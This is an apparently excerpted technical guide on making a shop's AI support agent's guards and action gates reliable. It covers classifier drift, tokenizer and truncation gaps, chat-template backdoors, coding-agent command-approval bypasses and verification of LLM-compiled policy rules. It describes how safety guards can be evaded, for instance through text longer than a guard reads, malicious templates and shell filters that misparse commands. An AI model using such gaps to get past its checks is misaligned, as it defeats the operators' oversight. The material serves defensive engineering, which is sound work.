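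The test should also include messages far from the threshold. Rounding explains a change from 0.51 to 0.49, but a change from 0.98 to 0.05 probably means that something is broken. A fault like the top-k one can affect any message, even when the correct decision is clear, so the shop should include obviously harmful messages, obviously harmless ones and a random sample of ordinary traffic, as well as some unfamiliar kinds of message, given Khan and Tiwari's results.

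The shop should count changes from "block" to "allow" separately from changes from "allow" to "block", and set limits for both before looking at the results. It could require that no clearly harmful message gets through and that fewer than 0.2% of decisions change in a random sample. A small test can easily miss a real difference, so finding no statistically significant difference isn't enough. For a formal guarantee, *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) recommends an equivalence test, which requires the shop to show that any difference is smaller than a limit it has chosen.

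If too many borderline messages get through, the shop can lower the production threshold. In the example, blocking at 0.45 instead of 0.5 would catch nearly every email that the reference would have blocked, but it would also wrongly block more emails. The guard can agree with the reference and still be bad at recognizing harmful text, so the shop still has to measure its miss rate.

The shop should repeat the full comparison whenever it changes the weights, number format, compiler, server version or type of chip. It should also run a smaller set of messages through the live system every day, because a load-balancing change like Anthropic's can send requests to the wrong servers even when the guard itself hasn't changed.

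## Tokenizers, prompt templates and truncation

A guard can check only the text it receives. If the shop's classifier reads only the first page of a ten-page email and the main model reads all ten, the classifier's approval covers only the first page. The classifier should read everything the main model reads. The guard on replies should read everything the customer will read, plus enough of the conversation to understand it. Missing text can change any decision, whereas rounding errors mostly matter when a score is near the threshold. None of this affects the refund limit, because the gate reads a structured record instead of the email.

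### From text to token numbers

*Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization*, part of a Hugging Face course, teaches the most common way of turning text into token numbers. Its tiny example text contains "hug" 10 times, "pug" 5 times, "pun" 12 times, "bun" 4 times and "hugs" 5 times.

The tokenizer's vocabulary starts with the seven letters in those words: b, g, h, n, p, s and u. Training then repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbors into a new token. The letters u and g occur together 20 times, so "ug" comes first, followed by "un" (16 times) and "hug" (15 times). If we number the ten tokens from 0 in that order, b is 0 and "hug" is 9. The tokenizer can now process the text "HUGS pun":

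1. Normalization makes the text uniform. Here it changes capitals to lowercase, giving "hugs pun".
2. Splitting separates the words "hugs" and "pun".
3. Byte-pair merging breaks each word into letters and applies the learned merges in order, giving "hug", "s", "p" and "un".
4. The tokenizer looks up each token's number and outputs 9, 5, 4, 8.

The tokenizer turns "mug" into a special "unknown" token followed by "ug" because m isn't in the vocabulary. It would do the same for "jug", so a model would receive the same input for both words. Many newer tokenizers avoid this by starting from the 256 possible values of a byte instead of from letters. Hugging Face's *Tokenization algorithms* gives GPT-2 as an example.

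A guard and a main model can differ at every step. Hugging Face's *Normalization and pre-tokenization* shows one version of BERT, an older model often used for classifiers, changing "Héllò hôw are ü?" to "hello how are u?". Hugging Face's *Components* lists several Unicode normalizers. One of them, NFKC, turns 10² into 102, so a guard that uses it may read a different number than the main model does. Splitting rules also vary. GPT-2's tokenizer keeps a double space, but BERT's discards the extra one, so BERT's tokens don't preserve the exact original text.

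### The same text in two models

OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) compares the company's own tokenizers on a few short strings:

| Text | Tokens for GPT-3 | Tokens for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 = 4 | 5 | 7 |
| antidisestablishmentarianism | 5 | 6 |
| "Happy birthday" in Japanese | 14 | 8 |

GPT-3's tokenizer encodes "2 + 2 = 4" as 17, 1343, 362, 796, 604, while GPT-4o's encodes it as 17, 659, 220, 17, 314, 220, 19. A guard whose vocabulary differs from the main model's therefore can't reuse the main model's token numbers, because most of them would stand for different text.

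If all Japanese text had the same ratio of token counts as the birthday greeting, a message of 512 tokens in GPT-4o's tokenizer would be 896 tokens in GPT-3's. Software that counted tokens with GPT-4o's tokenizer could then exceed the limit of a guard that used GPT-3's without detecting it. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) found a similar gap between two models used as guards, with 20 tokens for DeBERTa becoming about 35 for Llama Guard. The test used random sequences of tokens, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary English.

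Even with a shared tokenizer, two models can receive different tokens if the software processes the text in pieces. The small tokenizer above turns "hug" into one token, but if the software first cuts the word into "hu" and "g", the tokenizer produces three. Models are trained almost entirely on the standard split, so an unusual one can affect them. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, studied this effect on a language model with 7 billion weights. They split one token in two at each of 526 places in 20 sentences and measured the probability the model gave to the expected continuation.

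Most splits had little effect. The median split made the continuation about 10% less likely, and 39% of splits made it more likely. But the worst one made it about 56 times less likely, although the characters were the same. The effect grew with the number of splits for every sentence Wolf and colleagues tested, though the rate varied a good deal. They didn't test a dedicated guard, but the results are a good reason to check how a guard handles text that the software has cut up.

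### Chat templates

A chat model receives the shop's instructions, the customer's messages and its own earlier replies as one sequence of tokens. A chat template arranges them and inserts special tokens that mark where each message begins and who wrote it. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* compares two models that were trained from the same base model but use different markers. Either would perform drastically worse with the other's markers. Duplicated markers also hurt performance. If the marker that opens the model's turn is missing, the model may continue the customer's message instead of answering it. Many guard models are chat models with their own templates, so a template mistake can make a guard less accurate without causing a visible error.

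A template is usually a small program. It can add any text to the prompt, and a guard that reads only the customer's message won't receive the addition. GGUF, a common file format for quantized models, stores the template in the same file as the weights, according to *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026). Most people who run these models get the file from volunteers who have quantized and repackaged the developer's original, and generally assume that the template only handles formatting.

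The template is therefore a trusted input that also runs as code. A digest of the GGUF file can't show that the volunteer didn't change the template, because repackaging the file changes its digest either way.

A malicious template can also compromise the server that runs it. In April 2026, CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates reports of software flaws, warned that a template in a model file could run any Python code on servers using SGLang, a popular inference server. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-392* (2026) describes the same kind of flaw, rated 9.6 out of 10 for severity, in llama-cpp-python. CERT/CC recommended running templates in a sandbox that blocks arbitrary code. A sandbox won't stop a template from adding a sentence to every prompt, so someone at the shop should also compare the template with the developer's original.

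### A 512-token guard and a 6,000-token document

Suppose a customer sends correspondence of 6,000 tokens, about 4,500 words by the rule of thumb in OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?*. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* describes a guard that reads at most 512 tokens at a time. If the software cuts the text at that limit, the guard reads about 8.5% of what the main model reads.

Meta recommends splitting longer prompts and scanning every part. Developers often let neighboring windows overlap, so that a sentence at the edge of one window appears whole in the next. With a document of *L* tokens, windows of *W* tokens and an overlap of *O*, the number of passes is

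*N* = 1 + ⌈(*L* − *W*) / (*W* − *O*)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With an overlap of 64, this gives 1 + ⌈5,488 / 448⌉ = 14 passes, compared with 12 without overlap. The passes can run in parallel, so the customer may not wait any longer, but the shop pays for all of them.

Windowing also increases wrong refusals, because the usual rule blocks a document if any window scores above the threshold. If the guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless windows and the errors are independent, it will block about 13% of harmless 14-window documents (1 − 0.99¹⁴). Windows from the same document tend to resemble each other, so the true figure is probably lower, but the shop should measure it on long documents rather than assume the rate for short emails applies.

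Even 14 passes can miss a danger that depends on widely separated parts of the text. Suppose the customer mentions on the first page that the kettle gives small electric shocks, and asks on the last page whether they can keep using it until the replacement arrives. No window contains both passages, so the guard lacks the information to recognize that "yes" would be a dangerous answer. Overlap doesn't help when the passages are thousands of tokens apart, and neither does combining the windows' scores, because the guard computed each score without the other passage. *Prompt Overflow* (Zhou, Zhu et al., 2026) showed that attackers can exploit the difference between what a guard inspects and what the main model reads.

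The simplest remedy is a guard with a higher token limit, and limits have risen quickly. Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* list the limits of a commercial service that screens prompts and responses. Its filter for manipulative prompts could handle 2,000 tokens in May 2025, 10,000 that July and 65,536 in August 2026, which is enough to screen this document in one pass.

How a service reports an incomplete scan also matters. When the limit was 2,000 tokens, Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* warned that longer text made detection less accurate, "but no error is returned". Now, if text exceeds a filter's limit and the filter finds nothing, Google Cloud returns a result meaning "skipped" instead of "no match". The shop's software has to handle those two results differently. TrueFoundry's *Google Model Armor*, the documentation of a gateway that connects applications to models, describes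 blocking content when the result is "match found". Code that only did this would let a skipped document through.

### Attachments, languages and earlier messages

Customers with a broken kettle often send photographs. Google Cloud added image screening to its guard only in June 2026, as a preview. Before then, a main model that could read images might have received pictures that the guard had not screened. The guard still skips files and images over 4 MB and scans only the first 256 web addresses in a message.

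Some gaps in screening come from surprising rules. Until February 2026, an application could specify an expected language, and the service skipped any request in which it detected a different one. If a shop had specified English for all its email, a complaint in Spanish would not have been screened.

An attachment may also arrive as a link or a file ID instead of as data. LiteLLM, another gateway, can't submit such an attachment for scanning and blocks the request by default, according to its *Model Armor* documentation. If the operator has turned off the `fail_on_error` setting, the attachment passes through unscanned. An operator might turn it off to keep the service running during an outage, without realizing that this also lets through files the guard can never read.

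Ordinary bugs can have the same effect. Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor* records that the company's guard plugins failed to extract the prompt text from one of OpenAI's request formats. A team that tested the guard with a different format would have missed the bug. Kong released fixes for three versions of its gateway in August and September 2026.

Sending only the newest message to the guard recreates the kettle problem, because the mention of electric shocks may be three messages back. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* has a setting for which parts of a conversation to send, and by default it checks input but not replies. *Defensive M2S* (2026) trains guard models on compressed conversations, which reduces the computation needed to include earlier turns. But the main model still reads the original, so the shop would have to check that the compression keeps the details that matter.

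### Replies that arrive in pieces

Chatbots usually stream their replies, showing each part as soon as the model writes it, so the guard has to check unfinished text. In AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026), the guard runs about every 50 characters by default. A reply might break after "Because of the risk of electric shock, you must not", leaving "keep using the kettle." for the next piece. A guard that checked the second piece alone would classify a sensible warning as dangerous advice.

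Giving the guard all the earlier text solves this case, but the guard still has to predict where an unfinished sentence is going. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard trained to judge replies token by token. To find where each harmful reply became unsafe, the developers cut it off after each token, had several models continue it and checked how many continuations were unsafe. A harmless beginning can still lead to many unsafe continuations, so they added another model to verify the result. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains its guard to forecast how harmful the likely continuations are, which lets it intervene earlier. *FreoStream* (2026) reports that stream guards often block sensitive but harmless content. *SentGuard* (2026) waits for whole sentences instead, which is a reasonable compromise for a live chat.

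The shop also has to decide whether to hold text back during the check. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes both options. In synchronous mode, the default, each piece waits until the guard has scanned it. In asynchronous mode, the customer receives text immediately, and the guard blocks only what comes after it detects a violation. The shop therefore can't guarantee that asynchronous mode will keep all harmful text from customers, however good the guard is.

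The shop's agent answers by email, so it gains nothing from streaming. It can hold the complete reply and check it once, as the gateway in Bifrost's *Google Model Armor* does.

### Checking that both models read the same thing

The shop should log the exact token sequence that each model on its own servers received, after the software has applied templates and cut anything off. A log of the original email isn't enough, because it doesn't show what was lost later. The token logs contain customers' messages, so they need the same protection as the emails.

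If the guard and the main model share a tokenizer, their token IDs for the customer's text should match exactly. If they use different tokenizers, the software can decode both sequences and should compare the results as bytes, since a single token may hold only part of a character. For tokenizers that discard information, such as BERT's, Hugging Face offers software that tracks which input characters each token came from. The shop can use it to find characters that the main model received but no guard token covers. The shop should also treat any "unknown" token as a gap, and trace every extra token in the main model's input to the shop's instructions, the order history or the template.

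The shop may not be able to see the tokens of a model it rents, but it can compare its own token count with the provider's. In OpenAI's guide, a local program counted 129 tokens in a test conversation for GPT-4 and 124 for GPT-4o, and the company's servers returned the same counts. An unexpected difference suggests that something added or dropped text. Equal counts are weaker evidence that the text is unchanged, since two different messages can have the same length.

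A guard can also avoid needing a second tokenizer. *PGuard* (2026) describes a guard that reads the main model's internal calculations at each token, so it works from the same tokens the main model received. The shop could use this design only if it ran the main model itself, and it would still have to check that earlier software passed on every attachment and message.

The software should fail closed when the comparison finds a gap, when text exceeds the guard's limit, when the guard can't open a file, or when the software doesn't recognize a result. In April 2026, Kong changed its plugin to block by default when Google adds a filter that the plugin doesn't recognize. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* advises recording skipped and failed scans separately from clean results, because a reply that wasn't blocked may not have been screened.

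The shop can pass these customers' emails to staff rather than ignore them. If 1% of its 10,000 daily emails fail the check, staff will have 100 more to read a day, many of them probably containing long threads or large photographs.

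## Action parsers and tool adapters

A payment that doesn't match the record the gate approved can break the refund limit, whereas a truncated email can't. Suppose the model's output gives a German customer's refund as "1.500 EUR", which means €1,500 in German notation and €1.50 in English notation. If the gate's software uses the English reading and the tool adapter uses the German one, the gate approves €1.50 and the customer gets €1,500. This can happen even when the gate's rule is correct and each program works as its developer intended.

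The central fault of action guards is that the guard approves one interpretation of an action and other software carries out a different one. This can happen when two programs interpret the same text differently, or when one program looks something up twice and the answer changes in between.

### Two parsers for one language

Language-theoretic security treats a program's valid inputs as a formal language, which is a set of strings. The code that reads the inputs should accept strings in that set and reject all others. In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues argue that nobody can make a system secure in practice unless its valid inputs are simple to parse.

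Languages differ in how much computing power it takes to recognize them. A machine with a fixed number of states can recognize a regular language, such as the set of all four-digit order numbers. Recognizing a language with nesting, such as brackets inside brackets, also requires a stack to track which brackets are still open. Many such languages are deterministic context-free, which roughly means the parser never has to guess. Richer languages let one part of the input change the structure of another, and the richest are full programming languages.

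An algorithm can decide whether two grammars describe exactly the same strings if their languages are regular or deterministic context-free. For richer languages, no algorithm can decide this for every pair of grammars. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) adds that even for deterministic context-free languages, no algorithm can always decide whether one grammar allows every string that another does. An action guard may need this check because the adapter should accept only what the gate's parser accepts.

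These results rule out a general method, but a developer may still be able to prove that two particular parsers agree. The results also cover only which strings a parser accepts, and the shop also needs both parsers to interpret each string the same way. In the euro example, both programs accept "1.500" but interpret it as different amounts.

Disagreements like this have caused serious flaws. Sassaman and colleagues describe a test in which the same web certificate, a file that proves a site's identity, was valid for one site in one program, two sites in Internet Explorer and every possible site in Firefox.

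### Time of check and time of use

Suppose the shop's agent is allowed to attach any file in a public folder to its replies. The folder contains a symbolic link called "manual", a small file that points to the kettle's manual. The gate looks up where the link points and approves the attachment. A second later, a colleague reorganizing the files points the link at a draft manual for an unreleased toaster. The adapter then opens "manual" and sends the customer the draft.

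Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. The adapter should open the file once, have the gate check the open file, and send that same file. Repointing the link then has no effect. Somebody could still edit the file's contents, so if the approval depends on them, the software should make a private copy before the check. Checking the link again just before opening the file would shorten the gap but not close it.

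GitLab's *CVE-2026-34452* (2026) records a flaw in Anthropic's Python SDK, in a tool that stores an agent's notes as files. The tool checked one form of a file's path and then used another. An attacker already needed write access to the notes folder, which limits the danger. The SDK contained two versions of the tool and only one had the flaw, so a team that tested the other would have missed it. OSV's *CVE-2026-34452* lists version 0.87.0 as the fix. Mascellino's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reports that the security company Wiz found a flaw in how six products handled symbolic links. The flaw bypassed the products' approval step.

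Refunds have the same gap. If a manager approves an escalated refund on Monday and the adapter pays it on Tuesday, the customer may have received another refund in the meantime. The gate should check the order again just before payment and record the new refund in the same database transaction, which keeps other programs from changing the order between the two steps. If the payment fails, the database shows a refund that never happened. This error won't make the gate approve an excessive refund, though the gate may refuse a legitimate request until somebody corrects the record.

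### Command approval in 2026

Coding agents write software and run it, often through a shell, a program that carries out typed commands. Many of them let the user approve harmless commands in advance, so the agent's software has to recognize which commands are harmless. KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten* (2026) covers five security advisories, published between October 13 and 16, for four coding agents and a kit for building agents:

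| Product | Component at fault | State of the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Vibe | The command parser interpreted some commands differently from the shell. | Fixed in 2.25.4 |
| Roo Code | The code that simplifies commands before checking them changed their meaning. | No fix; the project has ended |
| JetBrains Junie CLI | The code that loads a project's tool settings could run programs from an untrusted project. | Fixed in 26.8.3 |
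| Z.ai ZCode | The code that opens a project connected to the project's tool servers without asking. | Unclear |
| Claude Agent SDK for Python | The code that resumes a session passed on the session's ID unchecked. | Fixed in 0.2.121 |

KIberblick describes all five as one pattern, in which the agent checks something other than what runs. That description is accurate for Mistral Vibe and Roo Code. The Claude Agent SDK had a related fault in what is effectively an adapter: the program that received the session ID could read it as a setting. According to Security NEXT's *「Claude Agent SDK」に引数注入の脆弱性* (2026), this affected only applications that took session IDs from untrusted input.

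The description doesn't really fit Junie and ZCode, which had no approval step to bypass. Even a product with an approval step may skip it. KIberblick notes that Claude Code prompts for approval before using a project's tool servers in interactive sessions, but loads them without approval in automated runs, where it can't prompt anyone.

Mistral's fix came out a month before its advisory, and the Claude Agent SDK's came out three months before, so anyone who waited for the advisory before updating would have gone without the fix for that long. Roo Code's developers archived the project in May 2026, but people can still install and run it, so a user may not notice that security updates have stopped. The shop's inventory should record who maintains each component.

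A survey by the security company Adversa AI gives a better idea of how common these faults are than the five advisories, which cover only products that have them. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) reports that the survey found weak command checks in all but one of the popular tools it examined, because the filters and the shell interpreted commands differently. Filters that first split a command into words did better than those that searched its text, but they still missed some cases.

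The exception, an agent called Continue, blocked everything the researchers tried, which is encouraging but doesn't rule out methods they didn't try. The survey also measured whether weaknesses existed, not how often anyone exploits them.

### Typed actions instead of command strings

A command string mixes instructions with data, and the program that receives it has to tell them apart. Databases had this problem long before agents did. Developers tried to screen queries with regular expressions, a kind of pattern matching too weak to follow nested structure. A better fix is to send the query and the user's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as part of the query.

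Bhattarai and Vu, who want to keep language models out of the TCB altogether, apply the same idea to agents. Their design has a finite set of action types, a type for each argument, a set of policy conditions, and a function σ that returns "allow" or "deny" for an action, its arguments and the context. The model only proposes an action from the set. If σ returns "allow" for that action, an adapter writes the real request.

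They state as a theorem that if σ is correct and every action goes through it, no model output can cause an action that is outside the set or that σ denies. This is nearly true by definition, and it assumes that the adapter carries out the action σ approved. If σ approves a refund of $60 and the adapter pays $600, σ is still correct, so the guarantee also depends on somebody checking the adapters.

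Argument types should be as narrow as the job allows. "Text" is a poor type for a session ID because it lets through values that the next program may interpret as something else. If session IDs have a fixed format, the type should accept only that format. A refund amount could be a whole number of cents between 1 and 50,000, with larger refunds going to staff.

### One parse and a small grammar

The action parser should read the model's output once and produce a record that no later code can change. The gate checks this record, and the adapter uses it to carry out the action without receiving the model's text, so the two can't act on different parses of the output.

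If the gate and the adapter run on different machines, the gate has to send the record as text, and the adapter has to parse it. This is much safer than parsing the model's output twice, because the gate's code can write each record in exactly one way. The gate should also attach an authentication code, a short value computed from the text with a secret key, so the adapter can reject altered or forged records.

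The format should be just large enough for the job. A refund proposal needs only three fields:

- the action, which must be the word "refund"
- the order number, with at most ten digits
- the amount in the currency's smallest unit, as digits without a sign, a decimal point, separators or leading zeros

The parser rejects any input that its grammar does not allow, including input with unknown or duplicate fields. The language it accepts is regular, and an algorithm can decide whether two regular grammars are equivalent and whether one allows everything the other does.

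Many developers would use JSON, a common text format for structured data. Sassaman and colleagues consider it close to what they recommend for exchanging complex data between programs. But it allows nesting that a refund doesn't need, and JSON libraries differ in how they handle a repeated field. A shop that uses JSON should therefore reject any JSON that doesn't fit the smaller format.

Sassaman and colleagues call a parser sound if it accepts only strings in its language, and complete if it accepts all of them. An incomplete parser can reject a legitimate refund request, but enforcing the refund limit depends only on the parser being sound and reading each accepted string correctly.

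Programmers often do the opposite and accept malformed input if they can guess what it means. This habit goes back to Jon Postel's advice that internet software should be liberal in what it accepts. Sassaman and colleagues object that it makes programs more compatible but their parsing less consistent. Strictness is also less disruptive with an agent than it was on the early internet, because the software can return an error and the model can try again within seconds.

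### Fixed names and limited adapters

Phrases like "my usual card" or "the latest order" can refer to different things at different times. Ordinary code should look them up and replace them with permanent identifiers before the gate decides. Otherwise, someone can change what "the customer's default account" refers to after the approval, as with the link called "manual".

An adapter should do only what the approved record states, so it must not fill in missing values. Suppose the payment company refunds the whole payment if a request doesn't give an amount. If a bug drops the amount, an approved $10 refund on the kettle becomes a $60 refund, which is within the limit but isn't what the gate approved. The adapter should refuse to send an incomplete request.

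The adapter should also accept only refund actions and contact only the payment company's address. If the company offers credentials that permit only refunds, the shop should use them so that a faulty adapter can't make other kinds of payment.

### From model output to payment call

The amount, the currency and the account each pass through several conversions on the way to the payment company. Any of these can change what the refund means:

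| Conversion | What could go wrong | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Model's text to amount | The parser takes a separator for a decimal point. | Accept only whole numbers of the smallest unit |
| Order number to original payment | The customer paid with two cards, so the order has two payments. | Look up the payment before the gate decides; send split payments to staff |
| Currency symbol to currency | "$" could mean US, Canadian or Australian dollars. | Copy the currency from the original payment |
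| Description to account | "My usual card" now means a different card. | Refund the original payment by its identifier |
| Approved record to payment request | The adapter multiplies every amount by 100, although yen have no smaller unit. | Keep the smallest unit throughout |
| Request sent to payment made | The connection times out, the adapter tries again, and the customer gets two refunds. | Give each approved refund a unique key, so the payment company can recognize a repeat |
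| Payment company's answer to order database | The software records a pending refund as failed, so the gate allows another. | Count a refund as paid unless the company confirms that it failed |

With these safeguards, the model supplies only the order number and the amount. The currency and the account come from the shop's payment records, so an email cannot change them through the model.

The yen error could be the most expensive, since it would turn an approved ¥6,000 refund into a ¥600,000 one. The payment company might reject a refund larger than the original payment, but the shop should rely on that check only if the company documents it.

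Using whole numbers also avoids a rounding error. Most programming languages store 19.99 as a binary fraction slightly below its true value. Multiplying by 100 gives about 1,998.9999999999998, and a program that then drops the fraction refunds one cent too little. The model can make a larger mistake, such as writing 60 when it means 6,000 cents, and the customer then receives 60 cents. The gate will allow this refund because it is within the limit, but ordinary code can at least state the exact amount in the reply so that the customer can object.

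The shop can test the last part of the chain very thoroughly. Write *E*(*m*) for the request that the adapter produces from an approved record *m*, and *D* for the payment company's interpretation of a request. The shop needs

*D*(*E*(*m*)) = *m*

for every record the gate can approve. With 50,000 possible amounts and three currencies, there are only 150,000 combinations for a given payment. A test program can generate every request and compare it with its record, probably within minutes. The shop can't inspect the payment company's software, so it should also send a smaller set through the company's test system, including the smallest and largest amounts in each currency.

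The model's output can take far too many forms to test them all. Sassaman and colleagues recommend giving the same input to two implementations and treating any difference in how they parse it as a potential vulnerability. The shop can do something similar by running many real and deliberately malformed proposals through the whole chain, with a recorder in place of the payment company. Every request that reaches the recorder should match a record that the gate approved. This tests whether the software carries out the gate's decisions, but not whether the refund rule itself is right, which is a matter for the written policy.

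### Agents that need a general shell

A support agent needs only a handful of actions, so the shop can define a type for each. A coding agent has to compile programs, install libraries and use tools that its developers may not know about. Bhattarai and Vu consider the objection that a finite set of actions is too restrictive. They reply that the operator can add any legitimate use except "unbounded, free-form execution", and that this restriction is a feature. The restriction is reasonable for an agent that handles refunds, but it rules out much of what people want from a coding agent.

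A better shell parser would help only up to a point, because a command's effect depends on the variables, files and installed programs present when it runs. The shell is also a full programming language, so no checker can determine in advance what every command will do.

Typed actions don't solve the problem either if they run code. If the agent wrote the project's tests, approving "Run the project's tests" means approving whatever those tests contain, even though the action has no arguments for a parser to misread.

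Typed tools can still handle much of the routine work, such as reading, searching and editing files. For some other tasks, the agent can propose a program from an approved list and its separate arguments, and the adapter can start the program without a shell. The gate then checks the same arguments that the program receives. But each program interprets its arguments differently, and SC Media reports that some harmless-looking utilities have destructive options. The list therefore has to specify which arguments each program may receive, which makes it long and hard to maintain.

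The agent could ask a person about everything else, but that person also sees only the text of a command and has to predict its effect. KIberblick sensibly advises developers to use automatic approval sparingly. When nobody can predict a command's effects, the operator has to limit the possible damage, and can do so by running the agent on an isolated machine with no valuable data or credentials and having the operating system check each attempt to open a file or network connection. This check happens after the shell has interpreted the command.

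## Written policies, generated rules and formal proofs

Testing can show that the shop pays exactly the refunds its gate approves. A formal proof, a chain of logical steps that a computer checks, can show that the gate's code follows its rule for every possible refund, including ones no tester would think to try. The proof applies to a mathematical model of the gate. The refund limit still depends on whether that model matches the real gate, whether the proof checker works, and whether the rule means what the shop promised its customers.

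### What seL4's proof assumes

The seL4 microkernel has one of the best-known proofs of any working software. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proof takes for granted:

- About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code (on ARM processors) are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code load the kernel properly.
- The hardware works as the model describes, and the assembly code manages its caches correctly.
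- Devices that can write directly to memory don't overwrite the kernel. Drivers for such devices need proofs of their own.
- Secrets leak only through channels that the model includes, which leaves out timing.

The compiler doesn't have to be trusted on processors where the team has also verified the compiled kernel. Virtual memory can change how the kernel reaches its own data, so the team proved a set of conditions that prevent this from causing problems. But the argument still depends on people having been careful to make that set complete, because no machine has checked that it is.

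Unnoticed assumptions are harder to deal with. Murray and van Oorschot (2018) describe an example in *BP*. A team proved that seL4 could stop separated programs from passing information through storage, but warned that the proof could miss any processor state that the kernel never reads. Within a month of the team's writing this, Anna Lyons found such a case on the processor type the proof covered. The kernel didn't clear one piece of state when it switched between programs, so one program could have used it to signal to another. The theorem was still true of the model, which lacked that piece of state.

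seL4's overview of its proofs also warns that users may expect behavior that none of the proved properties cover.

### Sixteen bugs in verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for the bugs that remain after a proof. They studied three research systems that keep copies of data on several servers. IronFleet and Verdi make the servers behave like a single one, while Chapar makes a weaker promise about the order in which users see changes. The researchers read the code, and tested it with lost or duplicated network packets and failed disk operations. They found 16 bugs:

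| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | A check tested a condition that was always true at that point, so it could never fail. |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the prover had crashed. |
| Interface to unverified code | 11 | A server assumed that one network read would return a whole request. |

Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the verified protocols, although they spent more than eight months looking. A year of bug reports for four unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs. They caution against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users, but the absence of bugs in the verified protocols is still good evidence that the proofs worked.

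Nine of the 11 interface bugs made a server crash or hang. If the shop's gate fails closed, such a crash blocks refunds but can't cause an excessive one. Verdi had a more worrying bug. It used spaces and line breaks to separate commands but also accepted those characters inside a customer's data, so the server could read one command as several. One crash occurred in code generated from the verified part of Verdi, because the code ran out of memory and the proof didn't cover memory use.

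The specification bug in IronFleet is the most relevant to payments. The researchers changed seven lines so that the server no longer ignored duplicate requests, and it still passed verification because the specification didn't require the server to carry out each request only once. IronFleet's developers already knew this and didn't consider it a bug, because their definition of correctness didn't include that requirement. A shop that relied on the specification alone to build its refund system could refund a customer twice, even with a fully verified server.

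When the prover crashed, IronFleet's build tool accepted any program, even one that asserted something false. The verifier reported the crash in a second message after its summary, but the build tool stopped reading after the summary. Fonseca and colleagues recommend checking that the tools reject deliberately false statements. The shop could include one such statement in every build and stop the build if the verifier accepts it. Fonseca and colleagues' testing toolkit, which concentrates on the specification, the tools and the interface, detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

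### Rules that a language model writes

Most companies write their policies in ordinary language, and somebody has to turn each sentence into a rule that a gate can enforce. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a compiler that does most of this work automatically. All three work for a company, Corners, which has published the rules and many of the test records but not the compiler or the gate. NOMOS has four passes:

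1. PARSE splits the policy document into clauses.
2. EXTRACT uses a language model to turn each clause into candidate rules. The model chooses from a fixed list of conditions, such as "the user has not confirmed", and names the tools that each rule should guard. NOMOS runs this pass five times, because the model's answers vary.
3. RESOLVE checks each candidate against the list of tools and their arguments, and repairs or rejects the defective ones. Candidates that appear in only a minority of the five runs are also dropped.
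4. MATERIALIZE writes out the surviving rules, each with the policy sentence it came from.

Only EXTRACT uses a language model. The finished gate runs without one and takes its facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so the agent can't affect the gate by falsely claiming that a customer has agreed to something.

The retail policy in their tests requires the agent to authenticate each user at the start of the conversation. The language model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated. That included the two tools that look up a user by email or by name and zip code, which are the only way to authenticate anyone, so the agent could never have used any tool. RESOLVE has a table of which tools can satisfy each condition, and it used this to exempt those two from the rule.

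The candidates for the airline and retail policies fared as follows:

| | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate rules | 79 | 53 |
| Structurally defective | 29 (37%) | 7 (13%) |
| Rejected as defective or too rare | 27 | 3 |
| Merged as duplicates | 42 | 45 |
| Enforced | 10 | 5 |

Most of the drop from 79 candidates to 10 rules comes from five runs producing the same rules, but the defects are still serious. Some rules depended on an argument that the tool didn't have, and one would have required the user's approval just to check a flight's status. When Yu and colleagues turned off all the checks on a separate set of candidates, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not work.

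These checks take little compute because they only compare names in lists. They can show that a rule is able to work, but not that it is right. One telecom policy required checking that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler produced a rule that passed every structural check but banned payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time anyone should send one.

Yu and colleagues caught the problem by replaying recorded conversations through the gate. In conversations where the agent had completed its task, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests (95.9%). The shop could do the same with a month of past refunds before switching on a new rule.

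### Fewer violations, and what they cost

In simulated customer-service tasks, the NOMOS gate reduced the share of the agent's database changes that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. The researchers counted violations using a separate, hand-written set of rules, because a gate would look perfect if measured against its own rules.

Part of the airline result comes from the agent making fewer changes, 116 with the gate compared with 353 without. It still completed 47.6% of its tasks with the gate, compared with 39.2% without. That difference could be chance, but the gate clearly improved how often the agent completed the same task two, three or four times in a row. Retail task completion fell slightly, from 52.4% to 50.2%, which could also be chance.

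The starting figures also depend on how strictly one reads the policy. The counting rules required the user to confirm each change separately. If one "yes" covers several announced changes, the airline share falls from 36.8% to 2.6% and the retail share from 13.6% to 5.3%.

Neither reading covers sentences that both sets of rules left out. More than half of the remaining retail violations (21 of 40) involved two clauses that NOMOS hadn't turned into rules, one of which restricts where a refund may go. The gate would not have stopped a shop's refunds from going to the wrong account, and nothing in the running system would have revealed the gap. Someone has to go through the policy sentence by sentence and mark which rule, if any, enforces each one.

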